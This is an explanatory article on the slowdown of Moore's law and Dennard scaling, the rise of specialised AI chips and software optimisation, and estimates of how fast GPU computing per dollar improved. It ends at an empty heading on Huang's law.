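# The end of Moore's law and forecasts of AI hardware, 2015 to 2022

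## What was ending when people said that Moore's law was ending?

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. For decades, computers also grew faster and cheaper at a similar pace. Between 2015 and 2022, many computer architects, the engineers who design processors, argued that this progress was slowing or had stopped, and they disagreed about what could replace it. This mattered to AI forecasters because AI systems need enormous amounts of arithmetic to learn. Two research groups, AI Impacts and Epoch, and a grant-making foundation, Open Philanthropy, measured how fast that arithmetic was getting cheaper and used the result to estimate when powerful AI would arrive.

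Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal ("floating-point") numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do per second. Price-performance is computing power per dollar, measured either as FLOP/s per dollar of hardware or as total FLOP per dollar spent. Much of the hardware is graphics processing units (GPUs), highly parallel chips first designed for drawing images that became the standard hardware for AI. Moore's law does not directly describe chip speed or price-performance. As *Transformative AI and Compute*, an overview written for AI forecasters, points out, extra transistors are building blocks that may or may not make a chip faster.

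### What Moore and Dennard described

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. A processor does logic and arithmetic by having transistors switch one another on and off. Manufacturers print transistors onto silicon with light, so finer printing fits more of them into the same area.

Moore's law was originally about cost as much as size. Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, until defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, some number of components per chip therefore minimizes the cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by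 1975.

Growth followed the predicted line for the next ten years, and *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke it down by cause. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which multiply to 640. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from cleverer circuits and tighter packing, which Moore thought could contribute another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. In an interview that accompanies a reprint of *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore says the popular figure of 18 months came from Dave House of Intel, not from him. House was talking about computer performance, and combined the two-year doubling with the fact that transistors were also getting faster.

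That second ingredient has its own rule. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues worked out what happens if a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's voltage along with its dimensions. Smaller transistors then use proportionally less power, and power per unit of chip area stays constant. The power a transistor uses in switching is its capacitance (the charge it must take on for each volt) times the voltage squared times the frequency of switching. Here is one generation, in which every length falls to 0.7 of what it was:

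| Quantity, relative to the previous generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5 | 0.7 × 1² × 1.4 ≈ 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 |

If the voltage falls with each shrink, a chip can hold twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and produce no extra heat. The same shrink at a fixed voltage doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even if the clock speed is also held constant, heat per unit area rises by 40% a generation, because each transistor produces 0.7 times as much heat but there are twice as many of them. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) concludes that a chip with ever more transistors and no Dennard scaling would eventually melt.

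The industry never followed Dennard scaling exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, into the mid-1990s, and only then lowered it in step with transistor size. Power per unit area still rose about 30-fold from the mid-1980s, largely because designers doubled the frequency each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold, as the rule prescribed. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) puts the peak at around 100 watts per square centimetre in the mid-2000s. By comparison, the filament of a household light bulb gives off about 70 watts per square centimetre.

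### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, changing the threshold by only about 160 millivolts changes the leakage a hundredfold. Leakage therefore limits how low the threshold can go, and once the threshold reaches that limit, cutting the supply voltage further saves energy only by making the transistor slower. From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onward, supply voltage fell slowly if at all, and by 2019 it had settled just under 1 volt.

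Clock speeds stopped rising in the late 2000s, and designers looked for speed elsewhere. They had already gained a good deal by having processors guess which way a program would branch and start on the work early. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Turing Award winners Hennessy and Patterson (2019) explain why this technique stopped yielding large gains. A modern processor may have 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of them branches. To waste no more than 10% of its work, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, and few programs are that predictable. On a set of standard tests, an Intel Core i7 threw away 19% of the instructions it carried out.

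The alternative was to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, but Amdahl's law limits the resulting speedup. If a share s of a program's running time is serial, meaning that its steps must run one after another, N cores speed the program up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). With 64 cores and a serial share of 1%, the formula gives a speedup of about 39. Hennessy and Patterson read about 35 off their chart for this case and estimate that about 45% of the energy is wasted. With a serial share of 10%, 64 cores give a speedup of less than 9, and the speedup stays below 10 however many cores are added.

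More cores do not help with heat either, since each one uses power whether or not it does anything useful. A chip's transistors cannot all run at full speed together without overheating, so the chip turns off idle cores or slows them down. Engineers call the unpowered parts "dark silicon".

### Four quantities under one name

The slowdown is plainest in processor speed. Hennessy and Patterson found that performance on a standard set of programs rose 52% a year from the mid-1980s until the early 2000s. The rate then fell to 23% as Dennard scaling failed and chipmakers turned to multicore designs, to 12% as Amdahl's law limited the gains from adding cores, and then to 3%, at which speed takes about twenty years to double. In the lecture on which their article was based, Hennessy and Patterson (2018) gave 3% as the gain of a single core over the previous year.

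The slowdown in transistor density is much more doubtful. Hennessy and Patterson date it to about 2000 and put Intel's processors roughly 15-fold behind Moore's 1975 line by 2018, a gap of just under four doublings, or nearly eight years. Rieger finds that the density of logic transistors nearly doubled every two years, on average, from the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s up to 2019, when it passed 100 million per square millimetre. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Hennessy and Patterson compare one company with a line that starts in 1975, whereas Rieger divides published transistor counts by chip area for a general list of processors and measures the slope over recent years only. Intel also had problems of its own. MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that the company had delayed its 10-nanometre technology by a year. Even in Rieger's figures, printed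 features were shrinking more slowly than in the late 1990s, and nearly a threefold gain in density came from other sources, such as transistors that stand up as fins instead of lying flat. The density of memory cells, which are harder to rearrange, grew only about 1.5-fold every two years.

Energy per operation kept falling, but more slowly. Rieger's breakdown implies that the energy of a single switching event fell 3.6-fold every two years between 1995 and 2000, and about 1.4-fold every two years between 2010 and 2017. The loss of voltage scaling explains most of the difference. Hennessy and Patterson write that Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012. Those dates describe power per unit area, but voltage had stalled some years earlier, as Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2005.

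Each square millimetre of chip was becoming more expensive to manufacture, but this did not necessarily make each transistor more expensive. Rieger, drawing on an Intel presentation, puts the increase per square millimetre at about 15% per two-year generation after the 130-nanometre technology, and at 30 to 35% per generation after the 22-nanometre one, when manufacturers began to print a single layer in several passes. If density doubles while the cost of area rises by a third, each transistor still costs about a third less. Design adds an estimated $100 million to $300 million for a large chip at 10 nanometres, which raises the cost per chip most when few are sold.

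Rieger also multiplies the gains together into performance per watt per dollar. For general-purpose processors, this rose 7- to 10-fold every two years in the late 1990s and 2.4- to 4.7-fold between 2010 and 2017. Before the early 1990s, it rose 2.9-fold. On that reading, the Dennard years were the anomaly, and what people took for the end of Moore's law was in good part a return to the older pace. This is a fair correction, but the return to that pace does little for programs that run on one core.

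### Dead or alive

Much of the public quarrel arose because people used the name "Moore's law" for different items on that list. For example, the last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which semiconductor experts had jointly published for years, came out in 2016 and forecast that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical after 2021. MIT Technology Review took this to mean that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt". But HPCwire, a trade news site, quotes the roadmap experts criticizing the press for mistaking "the end of one scaling method" for the end of the law. They expected density to keep rising. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) explains that manufacturers would stack transistors in layers. The experts were talking about transistors per chip. Tom Conte, a leader of an effort at the engineers' association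 IEEE to rethink computing, was talking about usefulness when he remarked that the industry had been getting more transistors since 2005 but that "they're really not all that much better".

Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer then at Intel, argued in 2019 that scaling could continue, and his argument was also about density. In a 2020 slide presentation, Intel's Raja Koduri credited Keller with the line that there is "still plenty of room at the bottom" and laid out a route to 50 times the density. Koduri starts with a threefold gain from closer spacing of the existing fin-shaped transistors. Replacing the fins with nanowires doubles that, and stacking the two complementary types of transistor on top of each other doubles it again. Two further doublings come from bonding whole wafers together and then adding more chips on top. The total is 48 times, close to the stated 50 and enough to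 sustain Moore's pace for about eleven years. This is a strong answer to the claim that density had reached its limit, but it is weaker on cost and heat. Bonding two wafers doubles the transistors per square millimetre of package, but it means paying for both wafers, and the heat of both has to escape through much the same surface. Koduri's slide on power is marked as illustrative.

In the best-known clash, in September 2022, reporters asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the GPU maker Nvidia, why its new graphics cards cost as much as $1,600. Huang answered that Moore's law was dead, according to GamesBeat's *Jensen Huang Q&A*. The fuller quotation in Slashdot's *'Moore's Law Is Dead,' Says Nvidia CEO* shows that he meant the end of "twice the performance at the same cost" every year and a half. This is a measure of price-performance, on House's 18-month schedule rather than Moore's.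 A week later Intel, under its chief executive Pat Gelsinger, declared the law "alive and well", according to Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore’s Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it’s dead*. Intel probably meant the law as defined in its *Press Kit*, a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

Both men had a commercial interest, since Huang was defending a price and Gelsinger was promoting a company that makes its own chips. Rieger's figures partly support both. A chip of a given size cost more with every generation, as Huang complained, and the number of transistors on it kept growing, as Intel maintained. Intel's phrase about minimal cost is hard to reconcile with silicon that gets 30% more expensive per generation. But more expensive silicon does not show that computing per dollar had stopped improving, especially on GPUs, whose prices need to be measured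 separately.

The situation in 2025 and 2026 is less clear, because Rieger's data end in 2019. The roadmap's successor, IEEE's *IRDS*, issued an update in 2025 and still has a chapter called "More Moore". This shows that the industry continues to plan for denser chips, but not what it has achieved. In Rieger's data, the cost of silicon area rises by about a third with each generation. If that is still true, density must rise by more than a third for transistors to get cheaper.

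## Could specialised chips and better software make up for slower transistors?

In their lecture of June 2018 and article of February 2019, Hennessy and Patterson argued that general-purpose processors (CPUs, the central processing units of ordinary computers) had little left to gain from predicting branches or adding cores. They argued that the next large gains would come from domain-specific architectures, which are programmable chips designed for one class of tasks, such as neural networks. GPUs are an early example. They also thought that software wasted much of the hardware it ran on, a point that a group at MIT took much further in 2020.

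### What a specialised chip does differently

Hennessy and Patterson think specialised chips gain most from a more efficient kind of parallelism. Every core of a multicore CPU fetches its own instructions, whereas a specialised chip can fetch one instruction and apply it to many numbers at once, which reduces the control work needed for each number. It can also leave the scheduling of operations to the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Intel and Hewlett Packard tried that in a general-purpose processor, the Itanium, which performed poorly on programs whose branches and memory accesses were hard to predict. The arithmetic of a neural network is far more regular, so a compiler can schedule it more easily.

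Memory matters almost as much, because moving a number takes more energy than calculating with it. Reading from a small cache, a fast on-chip store for recently used data, takes about 200 times the energy of adding two 32-bit integers. Accessing the separate memory chips takes about ten times as much energy as reading from the last and largest cache. A CPU has no advance information about which data a program will need next, so it relies on several layers of cache, which often consume about half of its energy. When programmers already know the pattern of accesses, they can write software that controls the movement of data directly and wastes much less energy.

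Specialised chips can also use shorter numbers. CPUs usually work with 32- or 64-bit numbers, but training a neural network often needs only 16 bits, and running a trained one, called inference, regularly needs only 4, 8 or 16. Shorter numbers require less circuitry and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second, which later complicated price comparisons.

Specialised chips depend on software that makes the structure of a problem explicit. A compiler can hardly determine from ordinary C or Python code which loops amount to matrix operations. In a domain-specific language such as TensorFlow, which Google developed for neural networks, the programmer specifies the matrix operation directly, and a compiler can adapt it to a GPU or to Google's own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

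### The first TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, for inference only, and aimed at a tenfold improvement in speed and energy efficiency. Inference consists mostly of multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights, the numbers that a network learned in training. The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 × 256 units. Each unit holds one 8-bit weight, multiplies it by an 8-bit input and adds the result to a running total. Inputs enter at one edge and move one unit per clock cycle, while the running totals move from unit to unit at right angles to them. This lets the chip read an input from memory once and use it 256 times.

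The grid has 65,536 units, and together they perform about 100 times as many of these steps per cycle as a single CPU core can sustain. The TPU has 24 megabytes of software-controlled local memory instead of caches. The grid and this memory each occupy 29% of the chip, and control circuits take up 2%.

On a weighted average of six inference workloads from Google's data centres, the TPU was 29 times as fast as a contemporary CPU and more than 80 times as energy-efficient. It therefore drew at most about 36% of the CPU's power. A CPU improving by 52% a year, the rate of the 1990s, would take eight years to become 29 times as fast, while one improving by 3% a year would take more than a century.

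The comparison excludes training, which the chip did not do, and the cost of designing the chip. Its baseline is a CPU, although GPUs were already common in AI, so it does not show how much a dedicated neural-network chip improves on a GPU. An average over six workloads can hide large differences between them, and Google chose the workloads to reflect its own business. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which presented the chip, lists Patterson among its many Google authors, so he was not a detached observer. None of this makes the result wrong, but the factor of 29 is a one-time gain, because Google could move a workload from CPUs to TPUs only once and further gains would have to come from other improvements in later TPUs.

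### Room at the Top

In 2020 Charles Leiserson of MIT and six colleagues published *There's plenty of room at the Top* in *Science*. They call the physics and manufacture of transistors the "Bottom" of computing, and software, algorithms and hardware architecture the "Top". Conte (2020) explains in *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore's Law* that the title plays on a 1959 address about miniaturization by the physicist Richard Feynman.

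For decades, faster chips had let programmers write code that was easy to produce but slow to run. A programmer who needs to recognize a spoken "yes" or "no", for instance, may adapt a program that recognizes thousands of words. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a summary from the group's own laboratory, calculates that if each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose, twenty layers of them leave 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the possible speed.

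The group's best-known example is a program that multiplies two square matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, one for every column of the first matrix, so doubling the size of the matrices means eight times as many multiplications. Hennessy and Patterson reproduced the speedups:

| Version of the program | Gain over the previous version | Gain over plain Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | – | 1 |
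| C | 47 | 47 |
| C, with the loops running on many cores | 7.8 | 366 |
| The same, with a better memory layout | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| The same, with instructions that act on 16 numbers at once | 9.3 | 62,806 |

Python is slow here because it interprets the program as it runs and has to check what kind of value it is handling before each operation. A C compiler does this work before the program runs. Running the loops in parallel then uses cores that were idle. The third change splits the matrices into blocks small enough for the caches, so that the program uses each number many times before fetching another. The last change uses the same lockstep parallelism that specialised chips rely on, but ordinary CPUs also offer it in a modest form, so none of the four changes requires a new chip.

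Few programs have this much to gain, because matrix multiplication is unusually regular and parallel, and Python is unusually ill-suited to it. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), written for the developers and users of PyPy, a faster version of Python, repeats the exercise and warns that the results are bound to be exaggerated. Its author had expected a larger gain from switching from Python to C. Hennessy and Patterson concede the exaggeration but guess that many programs could still run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

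Most programmers would also call a ready-made library instead of writing the loops themselves. In a similar run of the exercise, plain Python took almost six hours, the best hand-written code 0.39 seconds and Intel's library 0.41 seconds. People write neural networks in Python, but the heavy arithmetic happens inside such libraries, so AI programs already had most of the 62,806-fold speedup. The hand-written code in that run reached 42% of the processor's theoretical peak, so perfect code could have been only 2.4 times as fast.

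Better algorithms are a separate source of gains, since they reduce the number of operations instead of speeding them up. OpenAI reported in May 2020 that training a neural network to the level of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012, took 44 times less computation than in 2012. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law, which would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. An 11-fold gain corresponds to seven years of doubling every two years, so the computation needed must have halved about every 15 or 16 months. The result concerns one task, and OpenAI limited its conclusion to AI tasks that had recently attracted heavy investment.

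For hardware, Leiserson and colleagues recommended "streamlining", which means solving a problem with fewer transistors and less silicon. Designers can replace complicated cores with simpler ones or tailor the circuits to one domain, then use the saved space for more parallel units. Tao Schardl, one of the group, told MIT CSAIL that such hardware could run applications "tens to hundreds of times faster". The TPU fits this description well, since control takes up 2% of its area.

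Leiserson and colleagues expected gains at the Top to be opportunistic and uneven, with diminishing returns. Improvements would often be dramatic at first, then small and laborious. Smaller transistors, by contrast, had sped up nearly every program on a fairly regular schedule, whether or not its programmers did anything. An organization might not learn whether the work was worthwhile until its engineers had done it. Companies with enormous data centres, such as Google and Amazon, could justify the expense even for small improvements.

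### Who can pay for a faster chip

The same unevenness affects specialised hardware, because each design has a fixed cost. In 2018, bringing a specialised chip to production cost about $80 million in the newest technology and about $30 million in an older one. While CPUs improved by 48% a year, this expense was rarely worthwhile, because a specialised chip with twice the speed of a CPU lost its lead in less than two years. When CPUs improve by 8% a year, as they did between 2008 and 2013, the same lead lasts nine years.

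An economic model of this choice compares one specialised chip with a series of ever-faster CPUs that cost the same in total. It gives the number of chips a buyer must need before the design pays for itself:

| Speed of the specialised chip relative to a CPU | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | about 81,000 |
| 100 times | about 83,000 | about 15,000 |

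The slowdown of CPUs was therefore a reason to specialise. But the remaining thresholds are still high, and they divide computing into a fast lane of specialised chips and a slow lane of CPUs. Databases stay in the slow lane because their calculations fit specialised chips poorly. Scientists with rare calculations stay there too, because they will never need 15,000 chips. Small users might together have enough demand for a chip but cannot easily coordinate, although a cloud company can build one and rent it out to them. The split may also widen, because as large customers leave CPUs, less money remains for improving them, which gives the next customer a reason to leave.

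Two further proposals from Hennessy and Patterson would lower the thresholds. One was the spread of RISC-V, an open instruction set (the commands a processor can carry out) that reserves room for custom accelerators, or specialised chips. The other was to develop hardware in short cycles, testing designs in simulators and on reconfigurable chips before manufacturing them. A batch of 100 one-square-millimetre chips cost only $14,000, and at 28 nanometres each chip had room for a small processor and a small neural-network accelerator. This helps researchers try out ideas, but a large chip for a data centre remains expensive.

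### The accelerator wall

Even where specialised chips were used, progress might depend on the transistors whose slowdown had made those chips attractive. In 2019 Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the contribution of transistors from that of chip design and software. They used datasheets from 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much performance a chip's size, manufacturing technology, clock speed and power limit should allow. They then divided the total improvement by the improvement expected from these physical properties alone to get the "chip specialization return", the part of the improvement attributable to designers and programmers.

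Chips for mining Bitcoin, which compute only one fixed function, became 510 times as fast per unit of area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. In five tests drawn from three video games, GPU frame rates rose four- to sixfold in six years, with a design factor between 0.95 and 1.44. A value below 1 means that the newer chips got less out of their transistors than the older ones had. Neural networks gained more from design. On reconfigurable chips, AlexNet sped up about 24-fold and the design factor reached about 6, although it did not keep rising for the very fastest designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed the larger design gains to the youth of the field and expected them to level off.

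They then projected how much further each application could improve before hitting the accelerator wall if transistors stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation. GPU graphics would speed up by only another factor of 1.4 to 2.5, and neural networks on reconfigurable chips by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4.

Manufacturers went on to 3 nanometres, past the study's assumed stopping point, but this only delays the limit. A more serious problem is that the speed attributed to transistors includes everything they would provide if designers kept using them as well as before, which takes a lot of new engineering on a chip with many times more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge this. The small factors attributed to design also leave out the first move to a specialised chip. The best Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the CPU that miners started with. A factor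 of about 1,000 came from the switch from CPUs, and only a factor of 600 came from later improvements among the specialised chips. So the study is strong evidence against expecting another big jump from specialisation, but only weak evidence against the first.

SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group, published a discussion of the patterns behind diminishing returns. One is a fixed and simple task, like Bitcoin mining, for which designers soon run out of ways to improve the chip's design. AI mostly avoided this problem in 2019 because its algorithms were still changing. Another pattern, which fully applies to AI, is reliance on massive parallelism. This needs ever more transistors and runs into the same power limits as multicore CPUs.

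AI was as well suited to specialised chips as any use of computers. Its calculations are parallel and regular, reuse data heavily and tolerate low precision, and its buyers need chips in very large numbers. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that AlexNet ran more than 35 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. There are also signs that better chip design could still bring gains. In later modelling of deep-learning chips, moving from 12 to 3 nanometres yielded at most a 2.9-fold gain, compared with the eightfold gain that conventional reasoning predicts. The same modelling suggested that a sufficiently specialised 12-nanometre chip could outperform Nvidia's leading chips at 7 and 5 nanometres. That chip was a proposed design, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of what a manufacturer would sell.

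Users outside AI also get some of the benefit of specialised chips. In *Integer matrix multiplication at various precisions using AMX and IFMA*, van der Hoeven and Mezzarobba (2026) describe the arrival of tensor cores, circuits for multiplying small matrices, in both GPUs and CPUs as arguably the most significant recent trend in hardware. AI drove this trend, but they use such circuits in Intel CPUs to multiply matrices of exact integers up to 1,000 bits long. Users whose problems do not reduce to matrix multiplication benefit much less. AI researchers face a similar problem, since an idea that does not suit existing chips is harder to test and may fail for lack of suitable hardware.

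Leiserson and colleagues assumed that work at the Top needed scarce, skilled engineers, and called for more of them. AI systems have since begun to do some of this work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions are changed further. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%, and that it simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. These gains are tiny next to the 62,806-fold speedup because experts had already tuned the code. Automatic tuning may matter more in the slow lane, where much of the software has never been tuned by an expert.

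## How fast was computing for AI getting cheaper, and how long could that last?

Specialised chips and better software matter to AI forecasters mainly because they lower the price of computing. Researchers can measure this trend by dividing a chip's speed by its price and repeating the calculation for later chips. Published estimates range from a tenfold improvement every four years to one every seventeen. Much of that spread comes from differences in the chips, prices and calculation methods that researchers chose.

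### The old trend and the first check on it

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four earlier records. The economist William Nordhaus had found that computing power per dollar grew 55% a year from 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Growth ranged from less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% in the 1980s and 1990s. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when they counted instructions of all kinds, and every 7.7 years when they counted only FLOP. The records differed less for recent decades, and AI Impacts estimated a tenfold gain roughly every four years over the preceding quarter century.

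This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the four records drew on the same older dataset, and only two had any data after 2002. One of those was a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts itself found dubious, and the other appeared to cover only CPUs. Most of the figures also counted instructions rather than FLOP.

In 2017 Katja Grace of AI Impacts checked whether the trend had continued. Grace (2017) explains that measuring a trend over a short period takes much more accurate data than over a long one. If prices fall by a factor of a trillion over several decades, the trend is still visible even if a few numbers are wrong by a factor of a thousand, but over five years an error of a factor of three can hide all the progress.

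The two best sources Grace could find both covered GPUs. The first, compiled from Wikipedia, gave launch prices and peak speeds (the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked all the time). On these figures, single-precision price-performance was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The second was Passmark, a website that publishes test scores and current prices. Grace used archived copies of its list of best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile instead of the best, because the most extreme bargains appeared and disappeared and were probably errors. That measure doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12 years.

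Neither source showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so any break with the four-year trend must have come earlier. Grace thought there probably had been a break, but could not rule out that the old and new figures measured different things. AI Impacts also warned that its researchers had mostly looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes were likely to make the results look plausible.

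### Three answers for three kinds of arithmetic

Asya Bergal repeated the exercise with far more price data in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Passmark supplied 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. These were the prices shops and resellers charged, not manufacturers' launch prices. Bergal adjusted them for inflation and dropped the cheapest 5% of offers in each short period, since a discount on a handful of cards has no effect on AI progress. She then fitted an exponential curve to the best remaining prices.

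Bergal also separated three kinds of arithmetic. Single-precision operations became ten times cheaper in about 17 years, half-precision operations in about 10, and half-precision fused multiply-adds in about 5. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Neural networks consist largely of such steps, and the tensor cores that Nvidia introduced in 2017 perform only this operation.

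The statistical intervals around these figures are narrow (16.3 to 18.1 years for single precision, for example), but they leave out the uncertainty about which prices to use. With launch prices, the three figures are 12.5, 8 and 4 years. For single precision, part of the gap arises because the launch data begin in 2007; starting them in 2011 gives 13.5 years. Later discounts may explain some of the rest, since the best street price was already lower than the best launch price at the start of 2011. Bergal preferred street prices because she considered them closer to what people paid, though she did not know how well they reflected what a company pays for GPUs in bulk.

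Cryptocurrency mining explains little of the slow single-precision figure. Miners bought so many GPUs in 2017 that street prices rose, but if the data stop at the end of 2016, the time for a tenfold gain falls only from 17 years to 16.

The five-year figure is the most relevant to AI and the riskiest to extrapolate. A GPU has limited space, and circuits for one kind of arithmetic take room from circuits for another. If a manufacturer raises the share of a chip devoted to half precision from a tenth to a half, half-precision arithmetic per dollar rises fivefold without any advance in manufacturing, and only one more doubling is possible before those circuits fill the chip. Bergal suspected that some of the measured progress was a "catching up" effect of this kind. AI Impacts had already seen the reverse in 2017, when double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic per dollar stopped improving and then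 got worse, apparently because manufacturers were sacrificing it for single precision.

### Epoch's 470 GPUs

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. They fitted a single trend to all the GPUs, regardless of value for money. In that trend, single-precision FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

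Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also looked at two smaller groups of GPUs. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning papers, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but the confidence interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the full set could be chance. It could also reflect which GPUs researchers chose, because early AI researchers used GPUs of middling value and later ones used some of the best, which makes the trend look faster than the improvement in the GPUs themselves. For the 57 GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on about 2.5 years, the figure Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had assumed in a 2020 forecast of AI timelines.

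The differences look modest as doubling times but are large after a decade:

| Measurement | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, quarter century to about 2015 | 1.2 | 4 | over 300-fold |
| Single precision, best-value GPUs, street prices, 2011–2020 | 5.1 | 17 | 4-fold |
| Half precision, best-value GPUs, street prices, 2015–2020 | 3.0 | 10 | 10-fold |
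| Half-precision fused multiply-add, same GPUs and prices | 1.5 | 5 | 100-fold |
| Single precision, all 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 8.2 | 17-fold |
| Single precision, GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 6.9 | 28-fold |
| Single precision, best-value GPU of each month | 2.95 | 9.8 | 10-fold |

A dollar would therefore buy about 80 times as much computing after ten years under the old trend as under the 17-year figure.

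The estimates from Epoch AI and AI Impacts differ much less when they are calculated in similar ways. Bergal followed the best-value chips, so Epoch's comparable single-precision estimate is 9.8 years for a tenfold gain in performance per dollar, not 8.2. Bergal's estimate was 12.5 years at launch prices, and the 17-year estimate is longer mostly because it uses street prices and a later starting date. For ordinary half precision, Epoch's data on 91 GPUs imply a tenfold gain in 7.6 years, with an interval of 5.6 to 12 years that includes Bergal's estimate of 10.

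Epoch AI objected that Bergal's fused multiply-add figure rested on only nine record-setting data points, which is a good reason to distrust its precision. But Epoch did not measure a separate trend for tensor cores, so the slower rates it found do not refute Bergal's figure.

All these results use peak speed, except the 2017 Passmark scores. Using peak speed does not distort a trend if real programs reach a constant fraction of the peak. That assumption was doubtful for the first tensor cores, which had an advertised peak of 120 trillion FLOP/s. AI Impacts quotes an engineer who did not know of anyone who had achieved a comparable speedup on a real task.

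### When would GPUs stop improving?

Past trends don't show how long they will last. In December 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tried to estimate this from physical limits. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs. Epoch started with 21 properties that might affect speed and kept two, transistor size and the number of cores. The number of cores alone accounts for about 94% of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

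The model extends both trends until they reach limits. Epoch drew the size at which transistors stop shrinking from a range that is mostly below 3 nanometres, with a floor of 0.7, roughly the scale of a single silicon atom. After that, designers can still fit in more cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until the cores are as small as they can usefully be. Epoch based its guess at this second limit on existing chips, in which the core with the fewest transistors had about 600,000. It repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and progress ends in about 2033, with most of the uncertainty between 2027 and 2035. By then, a top GPU would perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ single-precision FLOP/s.

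The date for transistors is in line with the semiconductor industry's own 2022 roadmap, which Epoch cites and which expected this kind of shrinking to level off around 2028. But the forecast for GPUs could be too low or too high. The model leaves out chips stacked in layers, which were the basis of Koduri's plan for a 50-fold gain in density. It also measures transistor size by the name of the manufacturing generation, such as "5 nanometres", and these names no longer describe any particular dimension on the chip. Epoch found that the names still tracked the smallest real dimension closely, but designers can pack transistors more densely without shrinking that dimension. Other omissions make the forecast too optimistic. Rising research costs could slow the shrinking before it reaches any physical limit, heat enters the model only indirectly, and AI programs might not be able to use so many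 more cores.

For AI, the model's largest omission is the tensor core. It covers only ordinary single-precision arithmetic, and it predicts speed but not price. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ single-precision FLOP/s in October 2024, already within the range where the model predicts progress will end. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, reaches 8 × 10¹³, slightly less than the company's GB200 of the year before. Nvidia probably no longer gave this kind of arithmetic priority, since the company seems unlikely to have hit a physical limit that AMD had passed.

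### Huang's law

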